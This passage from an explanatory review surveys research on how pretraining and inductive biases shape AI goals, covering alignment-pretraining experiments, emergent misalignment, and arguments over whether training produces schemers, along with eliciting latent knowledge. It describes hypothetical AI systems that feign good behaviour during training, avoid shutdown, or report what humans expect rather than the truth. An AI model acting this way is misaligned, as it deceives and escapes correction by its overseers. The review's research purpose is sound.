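Small properties of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to response length. That is a reason to be cautious about similar fixes. Wang and colleagues, for example, reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code.

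### Changing what pretraining teaches

Showing that pretraining causes a bias requires changing the pretraining, which none of these experiments did. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

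The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios. One option was always a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that is useful for many goals. The invented documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
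|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The textbook scenarios are the fairer test because the models were not trained on any documents written for those scenarios. The good examples helped just as much there, but the bad examples made no difference. Good examples also helped more than removing the discussion of AI, perhaps because many of them described an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it.

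Part of the effect survived the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Brown and Young found that early goals persisted similarly in their maze agents. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so a model's final behavior does not simply match its early examples. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, instead of early on, worked almost as well after the later training.

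These models chose between two written options, which is very different from pursuing a goal over many steps. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition. They also found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. Changing how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave may therefore leave intact the associations that let bad behaviour spread from one domain to another.

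*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied how narrow training spreads beyond the trained domain, using small models and artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. After pretraining, all the models received the same training on the aligned versions, then narrow training on one misaligned task. Narrow training on a hard task spread further when pretraining had included more of the misaligned versions. The spread, relative to the change in the trained domain, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This is direct evidence that pretraining can determine how broadly a model generalises from narrow data, at least in a simplified setting.

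A designer can also train for a bias directly. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths used meta-learning to give networks chosen learning biases. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks, adjusting its starting weights so that it can learn further tasks of the same kind from few examples. The choice of tasks determines the bias. For a maze agent, a designer could use thousands of short tasks in which shape always marks the goal and colour varies at random. If the agent is then trained on mazes where the goal is a red cross, it should learn about the cross's shape before its colour, even though those mazes favour neither. To use this method, the designer must know in advance which kind of feature the intended goal will depend on.

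### Whether pretrained networks have selective associations

Pretraining could give networks a bias that depends on which cue is paired with which outcome. The networks in the earlier experiments were trained from scratch and had no evident source for such a bias. A pretrained model has seen particular cues together with particular responses many times, so it might quickly learn that one cue calls for caution and another for a certain layout, but learn the opposite pairings slowly.

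Garcia and Koelling's design would carry over almost unchanged. In every training prompt that calls for a special response, the user would mention being a child and the text would begin with the heading "Report". Some copies of the model would learn to respond to these prompts with gentle wording, others with a numbered list. All copies would answer ordinary prompts in the usual way. The researchers would then test each cue alone. A selective association would give results like these:

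| Cue tested alone (invented figures) | Copies trained to use gentle wording | Copies trained to use a numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a child | 80% | 30% |
| The heading "Report" | 30% | 80% |

If one cue were simply more available, it would have more control in both columns. To test whether pretraining caused the crossover, the researchers could pretrain a second model on text altered so that reports use gentle wording and answers to children come as numbered lists. If pretraining was the cause, the crossover should reverse.

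Some of the studies above come close to this design. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code format produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. However, they measured only one kind of outcome, and the advice format produced more misalignment with every dataset, so there was no crossover. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) also kept harmful answers the same and presented them in a model's prompt as either demonstrations or documents. The two framings led to different rates of misalignment, but this study also measured only one kind of outcome.

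A crossover does appear likely between the format of the training data and the format of the test, with each kind of training having more effect on tests that resemble it. Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for the answers as Python code, whereas training on advice has its strongest effect on ordinary questions. But any learner that responds most strongly to familiar-looking prompts would show this pattern, so it doesn't by itself show a selective association, in which the outcome affects which cue is easy to learn about.

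Domingues and colleagues tested the most combinations of dataset and behaviour, with 13 datasets and eight behaviours. Different datasets changed different behaviours. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found similarly uneven effects after training models to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety. The loss of refusals spread further when the training was about safety, and it spread more between concepts that the model represented similarly.

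Both studies measured where a behaviour spread after training, not how quickly a model learned to connect a cue with an outcome. Their datasets also differed in many ways at once, so no two cues had the equal chance to gain control of the model's behaviour that LoLordo's criterion requires. Selective associations in pretrained networks are plausible, but none of these studies demonstrates one.

### Text and survival as sources of bias

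If such associations exist, they come from a different source than the rat's. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, so it favours associations that are common in writing, whether or not they are true or important. Malicious characters in fiction tend to be malicious in everything they do, which may be why a network associates one narrow kind of betrayal with betrayal in general. Stories about treacherous machines can also teach it to associate AI assistants with treachery, even if no such machine has ever existed.

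Natural selection favors associations according to their effect on survival and reproduction. A poison can kill an animal that eats it once, so one bad meal can matter more than thousands of good ones. Pretraining has no such weighting. If knowing about a danger improves the prediction of one passage in a million by 10 bits, it lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per passage, however deadly the danger is.

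Reliability matters in both evolution and pretraining. Dunlap and Stephens changed what their flies learned easily by changing which cue had been reliable for the flies' ancestors, much as Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text about AI. But the flies needed 40 generations of selection among many individuals, while pretraining adjusts a single network directly. Text also records how people describe the world, so a designer who wants to make a goal easier for a network to acquire can write new examples of it.

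## Whether intended goals are harder to learn than their proxies

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Some researchers doubt that such changes to training will work on more capable agents. An agent that knows about its own training could do well in every level a designer builds while pursuing some other goal. These researchers argue that training would produce such an agent more easily than one with the intended goal.

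*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the arguments for this view and calls such an agent a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a goal later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode, knowledge of how training works, and a reason to expect that behaving well now will help it achieve that goal. Nothing suggests that the agents in the coin and cheese experiments had any of these, so their proxies are only indirect evidence about schemers.

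### Counting goals

Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins within an episode. To collect them for their own sake, the agent must value those coins or something that almost always comes with them. A schemer could value almost anything, such as stamps or paperclips in the distant future, because any such goal could give it a reason to collect coins for now. Many more goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than directly. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer unless there is a reason to expect otherwise.

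*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as a draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys. But the count is informative only if each option is about equally likely to be drawn. Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where someone will eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If the diner prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a looser argument that the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility until someone shows why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal.

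The count also depends on how finely one describes goals. In an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, winning a tennis match, winning it by a certain margin and winning it within a certain time could count as one goal or three.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 problems, the number of functions that still fit every training answer is

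$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Almost all functions that fit a set of addition examples give useless answers to new problems, yet real networks learn to add. Networks can represent the useless functions too. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with similar weights scored 98.5%.

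Evan Hubinger defended a version of the counting argument in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he replied that the objection was based on counting the wrong things, and that one should instead count the programs that implement each function, because a short program leaves room for many variants that behave identically.

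Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition takes 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the weights implement it. Memorising the training answers takes 600 bits, so only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings do that. Settings that implement the general rule are therefore 2⁵⁰⁰ times as common as settings that memorise, even though the memorising settings may compute many different functions. This fits the sampling experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues, in which simple functions filled much more of the weight space than complex ones.

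In his reply, Hubinger rescues the counting argument by turning it into an argument about simplicity. An agent that requires fewer fixed bits is both simpler and more common, so the argument depends on how many fixed bits a schemer requires. He agrees that his assumptions about that number could be wrong, and no experiment described here has measured it.

### A short goal and some reasoning

In his talk, Hubinger divides an agent into a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. He assumes training is demanding enough that any successful agent needs the same world model and nearly the same planning procedure. On that assumption, any difference in complexity between successful agents comes from their goals.

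| Why the agent behaves well | What its goal must specify |
|---|---|
| It has the intended goal | The intended goal in full |
| It seeks whatever its designers want | How to identify what they want |
| It is a schemer | Any simple long-term goal |

A more complicated intended goal takes more bits to specify in full, while the schemer's goal can stay as short as "gold coins, forever". The goal of seeking whatever the designers want takes fewer bits than a full copy of the intended goal, but Hubinger thinks it is hard to specify correctly. He compares it to a duckling finding its mother by following the first thing it sees, a short rule that fails if a human raises the duckling. Each such failure in training would force the agent towards a longer rule.

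Belrose and Pope doubt that agents have a separate goal at all. They think an agent learns many responses to particular situations, and its goal is an observer's summary of them. Keeping the goal separate would be inefficient, because the agent would have to store information that matters only for goals it does not have. The evidence from mazes is mixed. Mini and colleagues could often redirect their agent by changing one internal value, but several parts of the network tracked the cheese in the maze.

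Carlsmith makes a different objection in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. A schemer also has to represent what its trainers want, or it could not behave as they wish. The complexity of that concept therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the complexity added by turning a concept the network already has into a goal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. It compares an agent that has the intended goal with a schemer that has a simple one.

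| Component | Bits |
|---|---|
| Concept of what the trainers want | 5,000 |
| Concept of a simple long-term goal | 100 |
| Understanding of training and how to exploit it | 2,000 |
| Link that makes the intended concept the agent's goal | 40 |
| Link that makes the simple concept the agent's goal | 10 |

Each agent pays only for components that the network does not already have.

| What the network already represents | Intended goal | Schemer | Cheaper |
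|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 5,040 | 7,110 | Intended goal, by 2,070 |
| What the trainers want | 40 | 2,110 | Intended goal, by 2,070 |
| Both concepts and how to exploit training | 40 | 10 | Schemer, by 30 |
| The same, but a goal needs its own copy of the concept | 5,040 | 110 | Schemer, by 4,930 |

Hubinger's argument is strongest in the last row, and Carlsmith's objection moves the comparison to the row above it. The ranking in that row is easily reversed. If scheming needed just 31 bits of machinery that the network lacked, the intended goal would again need fewer bits than scheming. Pretraining on human text could move a network from the first row to the second by teaching it what people want. But the same text describes how training works, so further pretraining could move it to the third.

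A 30-bit difference can be small or large, depending on the effect of each bit. Carlsmith imagines a network with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. An average label for one of them needs at most 50 bits, so at one weight per bit a simpler goal would save no more than about 50 weights out of a trillion, which he considers negligible. But if each extra bit halves an agent's share of the weight space, a 30-bit difference makes the simpler agent about a billion times as common.

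Training data can normally overcome such odds. By the crossover formula, a rule that saves 0.2 bits per example makes up a 30-bit disadvantage in 150 examples. But a perfect schemer makes no errors in training, so the intended goal saves no bits by comparison and more data of the same kind cannot help. Carlsmith notes that if each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would offset odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one against the intended goal. That requires training to favour the intended goal, for example because scheming earns less reward.

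Hubinger considers the size of the gap unknown. He thinks a gap of ten bits might be easy to close, but one of 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

The simplicity argument also implies that, if training selected the simplest possible long-term goal, an agent trained to collect coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith finds this implausible. The proxies researchers have observed, such as moving right or collecting keys, were all closely tied to training. If familiarity in training makes a concept easier to use as a goal, it should make the intended goal easier to learn too.

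### The cost of extra reasoning

An agent with the intended goal can act on it directly, but a schemer also has to work out that behaving well for now best serves its own goal. This extra reasoning takes time and may also require additional weights. Among arguments based on what the finished agents are like, Carlsmith treats this as the main reason not to expect schemers.

Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that training penalises slowness much. His evidence comes from networks of different sizes trained to translate text. Those just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. He infers that the best solutions are simple but not necessarily quick to compute. However, the experiment varied the size of the networks' internal representations, so it is weak evidence about how much training penalises a few more steps of reasoning.

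Belrose and Pope argue that two known biases work against schemers. Deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when a subtle cue shows that it could misbehave without being caught.

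The bias towards smooth functions is well established, but it may not apply here. Experiments have measured it mostly on inputs such as pixels or strings of bits. A network that already computes whether it is being tested could change its behaviour based on that one feature, which might be no harder than responding to any other. The limit on depth also matters less for models that write out their reasoning, because each written step can build on the last. Hubinger suggests that favouring short written reasoning would discourage scheming on easy questions but might not on hard ones.

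Hubinger also argues that scheming could arise from the order in which an agent learns. Early in training, the agent has a rough proxy for the intended goal. Refining the proxy brings diminishing gains, so the agent learns how its training works before the proxy is accurate. Extending the proxy to cover outcomes in the distant future would then immediately improve the agent's performance, because it would give the agent a reason to use everything it knows about what its trainers want. Reward would no longer correct the proxy, since any long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour.

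Brown and Young's maze experiments support part of this, since an early goal persisted when later training did not contradict it. Hubinger offers no experiment that shows the crucial step, the change from a short-term proxy to a long-term goal. Gradient descent would make that change only if a small move in that direction already raised the reward.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the human answer

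A similar argument concerns honesty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In its main example, a network predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The network's internal activity may contain information about the tampering even though nothing on the screen shows it.

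Suppose designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They can check its answers only in situations that people understand. *ELK Proposal* explains that two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. One translates what the network represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from pictures of the vault. The two reporters disagree only when the pictures would fool a person.

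Whether the intended translator or the human simulator is easier to learn depends on how differently the network and people represent the world. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the hardest cases are those where the representations differ so much that translating between them is very complex. The human simulator avoids most of this translation because it needs only the pictures and a model of human reasoning.

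One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers respond strongly to changes in the network's internal state. ARC explains in *ELK prize results* that this could fail because a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the pictures. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without becoming more truthful.

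These arguments are about hypothetical reporters, and none of them measures how hard either kind is to learn. Pretraining on human text could make both kinds easier to learn. It teaches a network human concepts, which should help with translation, and it also trains the network to predict what people would write.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state part of the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both throughout training. If *U* and *Ũ* are the rewards that define the goals, and *S* is the set of conditions available in training, this means

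$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[\tilde U] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in } S.$$

Here π is a policy, σ is one of the conditions, and 𝔼 is the average reward under both. The red-cross mazes are ambiguous in this sense between seeking red things and seeking crosses. Friedl and colleagues prove that training might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside *S* if the goals require very different behaviour there and training might produce any agent that is optimal in *S*.

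They apply this result to honesty, which they define as giving the answer that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. Suppose engineers train an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineers never make mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, the agent may learn to predict their verdicts instead of reporting its own. If they make mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every optimal agent predicts the engineers' verdicts.

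Mistakes make the problem worse because the training data then favour the wrong rule. By the crossover formula, enough examples would favour predicting the engineers even if that rule took many more bits than honest reporting.

When the engineers make no mistakes in training, however, the theorem shows only that the wrong agent is possible. It assumes that training does not favour any optimally performing agent over another, but real networks have strong inductive biases, which might favour honest reporting. Friedl and colleagues therefore show that correct feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty by itself, but not that dishonesty is likely.

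### Predicting motives from selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) proposes that a pattern inside an AI, such as a motive, gains influence when it leads to behaviour that causes training to select that pattern. This kind of selection would favour an AI that seeks reward for its own sake, or one that has an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behaves well for strategic reasons. It might also favour an AI with a mixture of habits suited to different situations. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists some of the same candidates, along with goals such as knowledge, power and resources, which are useful for many other purposes.

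This approach can rule out motives that lose reward. For instance, if graders reliably prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, an agent that values accuracy will get less reward than one that values approval. But the approach cannot rank motives that lead to the same behaviour in training, so the network's inductive biases still determine which of these the agent acquires. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

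Observing a trained model does not easily settle the question either. *From personas to intentions* notes that most methods for describing a model's character don't look for evidence that would separate competing explanations of its motives. Many describe its behaviour in situations like those in its training, where different motives are most likely to produce the same actions.

### Which premises have experimental support

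Belrose and Pope argue, largely from the success of deep learning, that networks must be strongly biased towards generalising as people want, since otherwise they would have no economic value. A reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that this success partly reflects designers' skill at predicting and correcting networks' biases, because they collect more varied data and try again when a network generalises badly. But designers can correct only the failures they see, and a schemer's failures would be hidden.

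Another reply is that human evolution is a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in Korea and about 1.0 in China. People evidently acquired goals that led to reproduction in earlier environments but no longer do so reliably. This shows that a selection process can produce capable agents with proxy goals, though evolution differs too much from gradient descent to show how often training would produce them.

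| Premise | Which view it supports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks can learn a proxy while staying competent | Intended goals are harder | Many experiments with agents in games and mazes |
| A schemer's goal takes fewer bits than the intended one | Intended goals are harder | Intuition about simplicity |
| Predicting human answers is easier than reporting the truth | Intended goals are harder | Arguments about hypothetical systems |
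| Networks do not choose evenly among functions that fit | Counting goals is misleading | Sampling and training experiments, mostly on small networks |
| Pretraining makes human concepts cheap to use as goals | Intended goals can be easier | Indirect, from models choosing between written options |
| The extra reasoning makes schemers costly to learn | Intended goals can be easier | Plausible, but not measured |

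Some evidence about pretraining favours the intended goal, but emergent misalignment shows that pretraining can also make unwanted behaviour easy to learn. Hubinger considers scheming the default outcome of training, while Belrose and Pope put the probability of it arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The experiments support the claim that training favours some functions over others, which defeats the simplest counting argument, but the systems they tested are too unlike schemers to justify either view.
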